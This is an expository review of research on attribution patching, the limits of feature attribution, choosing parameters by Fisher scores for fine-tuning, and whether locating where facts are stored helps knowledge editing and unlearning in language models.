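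Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error that their correction targets to the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that recalculating one softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do, leaves a lot of error uncorrected, although Zhang and Wang did not test that method directly.

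These errors can change which components a researcher finds. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang decide which estimates need correcting by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

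A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in one GPT-2 test, and that errors on the same prompt often had the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, they made exact measurements of 256 neurons per layer, used some of them to estimate the typical error, and shifted the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by that amount. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check the neurons with the largest estimates.

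The correction made little difference to finding the most influential neurons, because both approaches found nearly all of the true top ten. When Zhang and colleagues applied corrections learned on some prompts to other prompts, the error in average effects fell by 75% to 79% on facts but rose by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect the error rose because they had mostly measured components with large estimates, whose errors weren't typical.

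The evidence supports using attribution patching as a filter. A researcher can use it to rank all the components with little compute, then check the top-ranked ones with exact patching. This check removes false positives but not false negatives. To look for false negatives, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components and use the results to put an upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

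### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The errors so far come from using a gradient beyond its range. Some attribution methods are designed to avoid them by considering how the model behaves far from the current input. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline, such as a blank prompt, to the current input. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near the current input.

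The main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes as that feature moves by up to δ, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user correctly recognises each one, for the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem states that

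specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on each, so no way of reading the attribution can beat it on both.

The theorem requires the baseline to include some values outside the range being tested, as a blank input or a training set normally does. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

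Two models with one feature each show why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the current input x = 1. Model A is the straight line f = x. Model B rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the current input than at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from the current input raises A's output and lowers B's.

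The theorem describes the worst case, which trained models might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which way to move the feature to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also near chance on images.

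Gradients still have three uses despite the theorem. First, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the plain gradient correctly distinguishes features that affect the output from features that don't. Second, attribution patching isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and researchers can measure its errors as they would for any approximation. Third, the theorem concerns conclusions drawn from attributions alone, so researchers can still use attributions to choose which experiments to run.

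Integrated Gradients succeeded at finding influential words in Liu and colleagues' test. This result is also compatible with the theorem, because the test replaced words with zeros, which moves the prompt towards a blank baseline rather than changing it slightly.

Testing the model directly always works if the user can run it enough times. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

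### Checks for a trustworthy score

In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some methods still highlighted much the same pixels, so those pictures could not have shown what the classifier had learned. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey list failures of this kind among the known problems of attribution, along with sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution score.

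Passing the 2018 test shows only that a score depends on the weights. Later studies compare scores with the measured effects of real interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested several methods on sparse autoencoder features and found that how closely the methods agreed with one another did not track how closely they agreed with measured effects.

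Scores can also change when developers retrain a model. *Signal or noise?* examined electrocardiogram classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, mostly with models based on decision trees. When two features carry nearly the same information, each training run may rely on a different one. Averaging over at least 25 models made the rankings stable, but training that many large language models is impractical. Instability between seeds doesn't invalidate a score for one particular model, because the models may really differ, but it matters when someone applies that score to the next version.

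Before relying on a score, a user should run these checks:

1. Make real changes of the intended size to high-scoring control points and to a random sample of low-scoring ones, and compare the measured effects with the predictions.
2. Change several high-scoring points together, since testing them one at a time would have missed the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.
3. Compare the score with a random choice of the same size and with cheap alternatives, such as the size of a weight or activation. In the SHAP study, the method's apparent advantage at ranking features by importance came from how active the features were.
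4. Recompute the score on a different sample of prompts or training data, and check whether the same points come out on top.
5. Recompute it on models trained with other random seeds if the conclusion is meant to apply to more than one model.

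## Whether sensitive parameters are good ones to fine-tune

The argument for fine-tuning sensitive parameters is that fine-tuning has to change the model's output, and a small change to a sensitive parameter changes the output more than an equal change to a less sensitive one. By this reasoning, an engineer who can train only a few parameters should choose the most sensitive ones.

By definition, small changes to sensitive parameters move the output more than equal changes to other parameters. But fine-tuning has to move the output in a particular direction, such as towards correct answers, and Fisher information measures movement in every direction. Whether training should target sensitive parameters therefore has to be tested, and experiments have given conflicting results.

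### What a Fisher score reveals about training

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, prove a link between a weight's Fisher information F and its expected gradient g during fine-tuning:

|g| ≤ s√F

The factor s depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and s is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. The gradient is the average product of the reward's deviation from its mean and the slope of the answer's log probability. F is the average square of that slope, so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

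Their example is the prompt "She drank a cup of". Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of 50%. A weight that raises both logits equally has an F of zero, because softmax cancels equal changes. A weight that raises the "tea" logit by 1 and lowers the "coffee" logit by 1 for each unit it increases has an F of 1. If the reward is 1 for "tea" and 0 for "coffee", s is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.5, the largest the bound allows. If both words have the same reward, the gradient on this prompt is zero. For a given s, F therefore sets only an upper limit on the size of the gradient.

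The bound is much weaker when fine-tuning uses written examples of something the model rarely does. Suppose a weight adds directly to the logit of a token with a probability of 1%, so that F is 0.0099. If reinforcement learning rewards only that token, the gradient is also 0.0099, because the model rarely produces the token and so is rarely rewarded. Training on written examples that always contain the token instead gives a gradient of 0.99, a hundred times larger. A low Fisher score is therefore a reason to skip a weight in reinforcement learning, but not when the training examples differ greatly from the model's own answers.

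Zhang and colleagues use the bound to explain why reinforcement learning substantially changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, which several groups had noticed. They argue that the likely next tokens tend to respond alike to a change in any one weight, as "tea" and "coffee" do when a weight affects drinks in general, so most weights have low Fisher scores and receive small gradients. To test this, they compared the average score with what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, the average score was 16% of that value before training and 4% after 1,000 updates. Some of that gap comes from the model's confidence alone, because Fisher information is usually low when one token has nearly all the probability.

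This explanation also leaves out how the optimiser turns gradients into updates. AdamW rescales each weight's step, so a weight with small gradients can still take steps of normal size. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite attribute part of the pattern to the choice of optimiser and to rounding, which can erase small updates to weights stored at low precision.

### Training only the highest-scoring weights

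Zhang and colleagues also tested whether updating only the high-scoring weights is enough to train a model. They ranked the weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher score before training, froze those below a cutoff and trained the rest on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, averaged over four training runs. The model scored 22.65% before training and 56.41% after they trained every weight.

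| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher scores | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65 | 23.21 |
| 0.1% | 51.41 | 23.90 |
| 1% | 55.03 | 31.07 |
| 5% | 56.01 | 47.59 |

Training the top 0.05% of weights achieved 80% of the gain from full training, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights achieved almost none. The top group also stayed mostly the same as the model changed, with more than 70% of its weights still in it after 1,000 updates of full training. In a smaller test, where the model learned from a larger model's judgements of its answers, training the top 0.5% achieved 89% of the gain from full training.

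Every mathematics run used the same learning rate, which favours the high-scoring weights. AdamW moves all weights by roughly similar amounts, so 1,000 updates to insensitive weights change the output less. With a higher rate, randomly chosen weights might do as well. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Adewuyi and colleagues, which argues that random subsets are enough for this kind of training.

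### Super Weights

The results are very different for Super Weights, individual weights that are associated with unusually large activations and whose removal can ruin a model. Subramanian and colleagues set two of them to zero in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.09 to 47,951. The same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples, so their positions don't depend on one unusual prompt.

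They then trained only the top-ranked weights and froze the rest. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice science questions where guessing gets about 25% right.

| Weights trained | Numbers trained in OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| Top-ranked | 100 | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| Top-ranked | 4,096 | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Top-ranked | 8,192 | About 25% | About 25% |
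| Top-ranked and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Random positions in the same layers | 4,096 | 64.2% | Not tested |
| LoRA on the same kind of matrix | 1.31 million | 68.8% | Not tested |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% | 77.3% |

Training the top-ranked weights left the models no better than guessing. Training 4,096 random positions improved OLMo-1B, so the small number of weights can't be the cause. The type of matrix can't be the cause either, because the random positions and one of the LoRA runs used the same type.

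The comparison with random positions comes from a single run. Luck is unlikely to explain a 38-point gap, but the smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. In a ten-run repeat, LoRA on the attention matrices averaged only 62.9% in OLMo-1B, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. In OLMo-7B it averaged 66.1%, which is worse than no training. The table therefore doesn't establish that LoRA is better than training random positions.

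The ranking method also limits the conclusion. Subramanian and colleagues describe it as a ranking by weight size in their methods, but as a list of activation-spike positions in their limitations. Size must have decided most of the choices, because only 58 positions in OLMo-1B ever produced one of the largest spikes. But size is a poor guide to importance: when they zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant type in each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, performance barely changed. They didn't rank weights by gradient or Fisher information. The experiment therefore shows that training a model's largest weights in isolation can wreck it, but doesn't quite show that training its most sensitive weights does.

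### Curvature, coordination and the learning rate

Subramanian and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is curvature. Each weight multiplies an activation to contribute to its layer's output. If that activation is M times the typical size, the weight's gradient is M times as large and the curvature of the loss is M² times as large. The ideal step is the gradient divided by the curvature, so it is 1/M as large as for an ordinary weight. AdamW takes roughly equal steps for all weights, so if M = 50, steps that suit the other weights would be about 50 times too large for a Super Weight.

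Their measurements only weakly support this explanation. In most layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the large activations averaged 5 to 10 times the typical size, so the curvature should have been 25 to 100 times as high as for random weights. It was 2.5 times as high on average, and the median ratio was 0.86, so more than half of the tested weights had lower curvature than the random weights they were compared with. Qwen2.5-0.5B is also not one of the models that collapsed.

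The other explanation is coordination: LoRA changes all the entries of a matrix together, whereas training a few isolated weights leaves the rest of their rows and columns unchanged. Coordination may explain how Morris and colleagues, whose 2026 work Subramanian and colleagues discuss, improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training only 13 numbers, each of which changed whole weight matrices. But lack of coordination can't explain the collapse by itself, because training the 4,096 random positions worked even though they were just as isolated as the top-ranked ones. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse's severity to the unusually large weights and activations.

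They also calculate that 8,192 weights would capture only about 0.0006% of the directions useful for fine-tuning OLMo-1B. This assumes that the useful directions are random. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest they are not, since 0.05% of the weights gave 80% of the gain.

A simpler possibility is that the learning rate, 0.0001 in all the training runs, was too high. Three passes through 2,251 training questions in batches of 16 took about 420 steps, enough for AdamW to move a weight by roughly 0.04. That is a fifth of the average size of the top-ranked weights, 0.206. Subramanian and colleagues measured an average change of 8% and a maximum of 31%. In one of the runs that included neighbouring weights, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, which often happens when steps are too large.

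Repeating the experiment at several lower learning rates would help distinguish the explanations. If curvature caused the collapse, small enough steps should prevent it. Training should fail to help at any learning rate if changing only these weights is itself harmful.

### Large gradients and large relative changes

*GEM* (Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning the weights with the largest gradients to fine-tuning weights chosen at random. Each method trained 0.1% of the weights in three models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on seven language tasks. Choosing by gradient gave a lower average score than choosing at random in all three models. In OPT-1.3B, the average was 71.4 by gradient and 75.0 at random.

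Their own method, GEM, scored 77.5, slightly above the 77.0 from training every weight. It ranks weights by their gradient divided by their size, because a given step changes a small weight proportionally more. It also gives more trainable weights to layers where these ratios are large and spread across many weights.

The allocation between layers seems to matter more than the ranking within them. Kang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose an equal number of trainable weights in every layer, on two tasks in each model. In all six cases, this did worse than choosing weights at random, also in equal numbers per layer. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, OPT-1.3B scored 80.5 with the ratio alone, 81.2 with random weights and 82.2 with the full method. They didn't try random weights with GEM's allocation, so their results don't show whether the ratio helps when that allocation is used.

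Like a Fisher score, the ratio depends on how the model is written, although Kang and colleagues call it scale-invariant. In the earlier example of weights a and b, rewriting the model makes the ratio for a 100 times smaller. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, instead of dividing by it, would remove this dependence.

### Choosing whole layers

Pang and colleagues train LoRA corrections in the layers where the similarity between the layer's input and output is below 0.85, and freeze the others. This similarity is their substitute for the Fisher score and takes less compute to calculate. The layers they train tend to have high Fisher scores.

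They fine-tuned four models on mathematics, then tested them on both mathematics and commonsense reasoning to see how much of their other ability they kept. Each cell in the table gives the average mathematics score followed by the average commonsense score, in per cent. "Random layers" means the same number of layers, chosen at random.

| Model | Before training | LoRA in all layers | Random layers | Selected layers |
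|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

The largest improvement in commonsense scores was 14.3 points, in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of it came from training fewer layers, since training random layers gave 12.9 of those points. In the other three models, most of the improvement came from the choice of layers. Selected layers also beat random ones on mathematics in every model, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the scores have no error bars.

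The commonsense scores probably reflect more than commonsense. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0% before training, far below the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and then rose to 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on code. Code seems unlikely to teach a model that much commonsense. The model more likely learned to answer in the format the test expects.

Pang and colleagues never select layers directly by Fisher score, so their results support doing so only through the score's correlation with similarity. A layer that changes its input a lot might be a good one to train for reasons unrelated to Fisher information. They also calculate Fisher scores only on data for the new task, so the scores don't measure how much the model's other abilities depend on a layer. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, does almost the opposite, using Fisher scores from earlier tasks to limit changes to sensitive weights. Combined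 with LoRA in Llama-3.2-3B, it kept the commonsense score at 50.9%, lower than training random layers did.

A less drastic option is to train every layer but give sensitive ones a larger LoRA rank, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) do in *TsqLoRA*. They report small gains over versions without this adjustment. But several of the scores for those versions are identical to those for ordinary LoRA, which also lacks their method of selecting training data, so better data may explain some of the gains.

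Layer rankings are at least quick to compute. In Pang and colleagues' test on Llama-3.2-3B, the similarity ranking from a single example had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from 1,000 examples. *GradPruner* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2026) found that squared gradients from the first 1% of training steps identified much the same important layers as those from a full run. That ranking was used to decide which layers to remove, so the result doesn't show which layers are best to train.

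### Freezing weights as training proceeds

A ranking made before training can't reflect how quickly each part of the model adapts. In *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026) start by training every weight in an image model and freeze groups of weights as training proceeds. At intervals, they build a histogram of the Fisher scores in each group and compare it with the previous one. They treat a group as finished when its histogram has nearly stopped changing, even if its scores are high.

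They compared this signal, called structural drift, with five alternatives on eight image-classification tasks. The table gives the average number of trainable weights because the number varies during training.

| Signal for keeping a group trainable | Accuracy | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the distribution of Fisher scores (structural drift) | 82.7% | 7.0 million |
| Size of recent weight updates | 77.8% | 5.6 million |
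| Size of Fisher scores | 76.0% | 11.6 million |
| Size of gradients | 70.7% | 8.1 million |
| Random choice | 63.8% | 4.0 million |
| Change in the size of Fisher scores | 37.2% | 1.0 million |

Structural drift beat the size of the Fisher scores by 6.6 points, but the comparison is uneven. When the size of the scores was the signal, nearly all of the model's 22 million weights stayed trainable on four tasks, but fewer than 2 million did on the other four. On the first four tasks, score size did slightly better than structural drift, averaging 84.6% against 83.7%. Much of structural drift's overall lead comes from one task, CIFAR-100, where it scored 57.1% against 16.5%. Without that task, it leads by 1.8 points. The main advantage of structural drift may be that it never froze too much of the model too early.

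Rostami and colleagues also compared their method, structural drift, with others on a wider set of 19 tasks. Structural drift had the highest average score, 61.6%, followed by full fine-tuning at 60.0%. LoRA averaged 59.3%, while FISH-Mask, which picks the 2% of weights with the highest Fisher scores before training, averaged 57.1% despite training far more parameters than LoRA.

### Why scores may suit layers better than single weights

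A layer of a language model contains millions of weights, and LoRA can change them in a vast number of combinations. A layer's score only needs to indicate that some combination would help, because training can find it. Training a single weight can only raise or lower it. If neither helps, a high score doesn't make the weight worth training, and if the weight is very sensitive, even a modest change may damage the model.

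LoRA can also reach the same result in many ways. Subramanian and colleagues identified the 1,000 positions where LoRA had changed OLMo-1B most, froze the parts of LoRA's matrices responsible for them and continued training. Accuracy was 62.8%, against 62.7% for ordinary LoRA, so even the largest changes weren't essential.

Choosing layers also requires a less accurate score than choosing single weights. Layers chosen by a poor ranking will still include many useful weights, which is why random layers did nearly as well on mathematics in Pang and colleagues' experiments. When Zhang and colleagues trained 0.05% of the weights, choosing them at random missed almost everything useful, and a poor ranking of single weights can do the same.

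Two differences may explain why Zhang and colleagues succeeded with Fisher scores even though scores seem to fail for single weights. They trained 0.05% of their model, or about 850,000 weights, which is roughly 100 times as many as the largest set of top-ranked weights that Subramanian and colleagues trained without neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also ranked weights across the whole model, so the scores determined how many were trained in each layer and matrix, while the random weights were spread evenly. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this allocation could account for much of the benefit.

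A fairer control would choose weights at random within each matrix, taking as many from each as the Fisher ranking does. It would also tune the learning rate for each set of weights. If fine-tuning the random weights worked just as well, an engineer could use Fisher scores to decide how much of each matrix to train and ignore the scores of individual weights.

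## Whether locating stored knowledge shows where to edit or unlearn it

Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly cast doubt on the idea behind many editing and unlearning methods, which is that an engineer could correct or delete a fact by changing only the few weights that hold it. Researchers call the search for those weights localization. The idea assumes that a single fact could sit in a small part of a model, even though skill at mathematics may depend on weights throughout it.

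### Causal tracing and edit success

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that looks for the layers that carry a fact. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In the example, the probability fell to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

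If the probability returns to 46.2%, those layers recover half the loss and score 0.5.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then tried to replace each with a false one at nine different layers. The edits used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP matrix. A layer's tracing score barely predicted how well an edit there worked, although edits should work best at high-scoring layers if facts are easiest to change where the model holds them. The correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

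ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little explanatory power for three other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

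Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Causal tracing may therefore correctly identify where a fact is stored without helping to choose which layer to edit.

### Random locations can work as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found something similar for truthfulness. They began by applying an existing steering method to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a vector to the output of each of those heads. Steering these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

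That comparison favours the selected heads, because the method calculates its vectors from the same activations as the probes. A head with a poor probe also tends to get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 selected ones, and both did about as well as a correction trained across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the correction across all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

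These edits are only partly local. Each one adds a vector only at the chosen heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer, so an edit to one head can use information from the others. The experiment still undermines the common argument in interpretability research that a behaviour must reside in a component if changing that component changes the behaviour.

Random locations also do well in unlearning. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three localization methods on a model that had to forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. They updated only value vectors, which an MLP adds together in varying proportions to produce its output. Each method chose the 10% of value vectors it scored as most relevant to the unwanted facts. The table shows how well each choice combined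 forgetting with retention over the whole course of unlearning, with higher scores being better.

| Choice of value vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random selection ranked first in both models, but in Llama its lead over WAGLE was no larger than the spread between random draws. Lee and colleagues had to adapt both WAGLE, which normally selects individual weights, and MemFlex, which selects LoRA modules.

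Perhaps the three methods simply failed to find the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right answer:

1. Train a model on the facts it should keep.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random, and train only those on the facts it will later have to forget.
3. Unlearn these facts by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

They compared the two regions in two models, using four unlearning methods in each. The true region had no significant advantage in any of the eight comparisons, and the average scores never differed by more than 0.007. In Llama, they also tried a more direct kind of unlearning, training each MLP to match its output in the model from step 1, which had never seen the facts. The wrong region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one.

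### Models with a known storage site

Ordinary models come with no record of which weights store a given fact. A researcher could run an attribution method and treat the weights it picks as the correct ones, but testing a second method against them shows only whether the two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing where in the model to store the facts before training it on them.

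The researchers started from two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and 1,200 synthetic people with email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a mask, a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights. The masks covered most of the model but left out the input embeddings, the last two layers and some other parts. When a training text concerned someone in a group, the software set the gradients of all other weights to zero, so only that group's 5% could change. Ordinary text, mixed in with the personal data, updated every weight. When each mask held only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models didn't memorise the data well enough to use.

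Three of the groups supply facts to forget and three supply facts to keep. Boglioni and colleagues measure localization precision as an AUROC, the probability that a random weight inside the forget masks shows more sign of unlearning, such as a larger change, than a random one outside them. A method that changes weights without regard to the masks scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

They tested three published methods. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers and can change any weight. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first select which components to change. For comparison, an "oracle" method is given the true masks and can change only the weights inside them. It uses gradient difference (GradDiff), which raises the loss on facts to forget and lowers it on facts to keep. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model; MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

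| Method | Localization precision | Forgotten addresses: tokens still correct | Retained facts: tokens correct | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

The oracle's high precision follows from its design, so SimNPO's result is more informative. SimNPO removed most of the addresses while spreading its changes almost evenly over the model. This did more harm in the 7B model, where SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points and the oracle lowered it by 1.5. MemFlex removed the addresses from that model as thoroughly as the oracle and also lowered the score by 1.5 points, with a precision of 0.500. But after MemFlex, the model gave the correct retained answers a probability of almost zero, compared with 99.9%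 after the oracle.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data. They trained each model to answer questions about a separate set of people, then asked it up to 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten profiles. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer and the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle, and in the 7B model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

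The oracle is given the true site, but it also uses a different objective from the other methods and changes only 15% of the weights covered by the masking scheme. Running the same objective on a random 15% of those weights would show how much the true site contributes, but Boglioni and colleagues don't report this control. Their attack was also mild, because it trained only small corrections to the last two layers.

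### When another site works better

Qian and colleagues also planted facts in known places, but to test whether the storage site is the best place to unlearn them. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts by one of two routes, the model's own weights or LoRA. A localization score identified which route had been used with an AUROC of 0.981. They then unlearned each of 36 facts by both routes, training about 6 million parameters each time. They used the NPO objective, which treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid and which SimNPO simplifies.

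The storage site was the better place to unlearn for only 17 of the 36 facts, while LoRA was better for 35. The facts appear to have come in 18 pairs, with one fact in each pair taught through LoRA and the other through the model's own weights. If so, unlearning each fact where it was stored would mean using LoRA for half the facts and the model's own weights for the other half. Since LoRA was nearly always better, this rule could be right only about half the time, however accurate the localization. The experiment therefore shows that a large difference between two routes can outweigh any benefit from acting at the right site. Two routes that were equally good at unlearning would give a fairer test of whether the site matters.

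### The Intervention Score

Qian and colleagues propose scoring the planned update instead of the storage site. Suppose that a small step of unlearning would move a group of weights in direction d, and let g be the gradient of some loss with respect to the same weights. To first order, the step changes that loss in proportion to the inner product of the two vectors:

e = g · d

They calculate e for four losses: on the facts to forget (F), on the facts to keep (R), on protected behaviour that the retained data doesn't cover (P), and on neutral material (N). A positive e_F predicts forgetting, and a positive e_R or e_P predicts damage. The Intervention Score combines them:

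score = (e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0)) / (|e_N| + ε)

The numerator is the predicted forgetting minus the worse of the two kinds of damage. The denominator penalises groups where the update would disturb the model's behaviour generally. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose two groups have two weights each, and the update follows the gradient that raises the loss on the facts to forget. Let e_N be 1 and e_P be 0 in both groups, and ignore ε.

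| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on facts to forget | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Gradient on facts to keep | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| e_F | 25 | 9 |
| e_R | 21 | 0 |
| Intervention Score | 4 | 9 |

Group A would rank first on a plain sensitivity score, because e_F is almost three times as large there. For this simple update, e_F is the squared length of the forgetting gradient, which is closely related to an empirical Fisher score. But the same step in A would raise the loss on the facts to keep nearly as much as on the facts to forget. Group B also affects the facts to keep, with a gradient of length 4, but the update in B is at right angles to that gradient, so to first order it doesn't raise the loss on those facts.

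Fisher information can't make this distinction because it squares the gradients, which discards their signs, and doesn't use the planned update. The Intervention Score uses both, so it can select different weights for different unlearning objectives. On one dataset, the sets selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their weights.

The score also has weaknesses. It uses gradients from the start of unlearning and ignores how the optimiser rescales each step. Dividing by |e_N| can also give high scores to groups that have very little effect. If ε is tiny, a group with an e_F of 0.1, an e_N of 0.001 and no predicted damage scores 100, far above group B, although updating it would cause almost no forgetting.

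### Where the Intervention Score won and lost

In the main tests, Qian and colleagues treated each column of certain MLP matrices as a group and updated the highest-scoring columns up to a fixed budget. Late in the run, they sometimes swapped a few columns for others, but under NPO and SimNPO this improved the results by less than 0.01 on average. They judged each method by J, their score for forgetting minus damage. J's scale varies between tests, so only scores from the same test are comparable.

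The method's clearest successes were on LACUNA's 7B model. Under NPO, it averaged 6.19, compared with 5.35 to 5.76 for three other ways of choosing weights. Under SimNPO, it averaged 1.78, compared with 1.21 to 1.27. It scored higher in at least 8 of the 12 runs in each comparison.

On a dataset based on TOFU, it won 19 of 20 comparisons with ten alternatives, but its lead over random choice was only 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO. Random choice beat seven of the other nine methods under both objectives, much as Lee and colleagues had found. But on LACUNA, random choice came last or second to last among ten methods that didn't use the Intervention Score. Localization may help more on LACUNA because training confined the personal data to particular weights.

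The method did worse under GradDiff. It averaged 102.6 across LACUNA's four kinds of personal data, and five of the eight competing methods scored higher, with the best averaging 109.7. Birth cities accounted for most of the gap. Without them, the method led that competitor by 0.01, but it trailed by 0.86 when Qian and colleagues repeated the test with new random seeds.

The rival methods' rankings also depended on the unlearning objective. Projected Causal, a causal localization method, ranked first of the ten under NPO but eighth under SimNPO, on the same model and facts. The best weights to change with one unlearning method may therefore not suit another.

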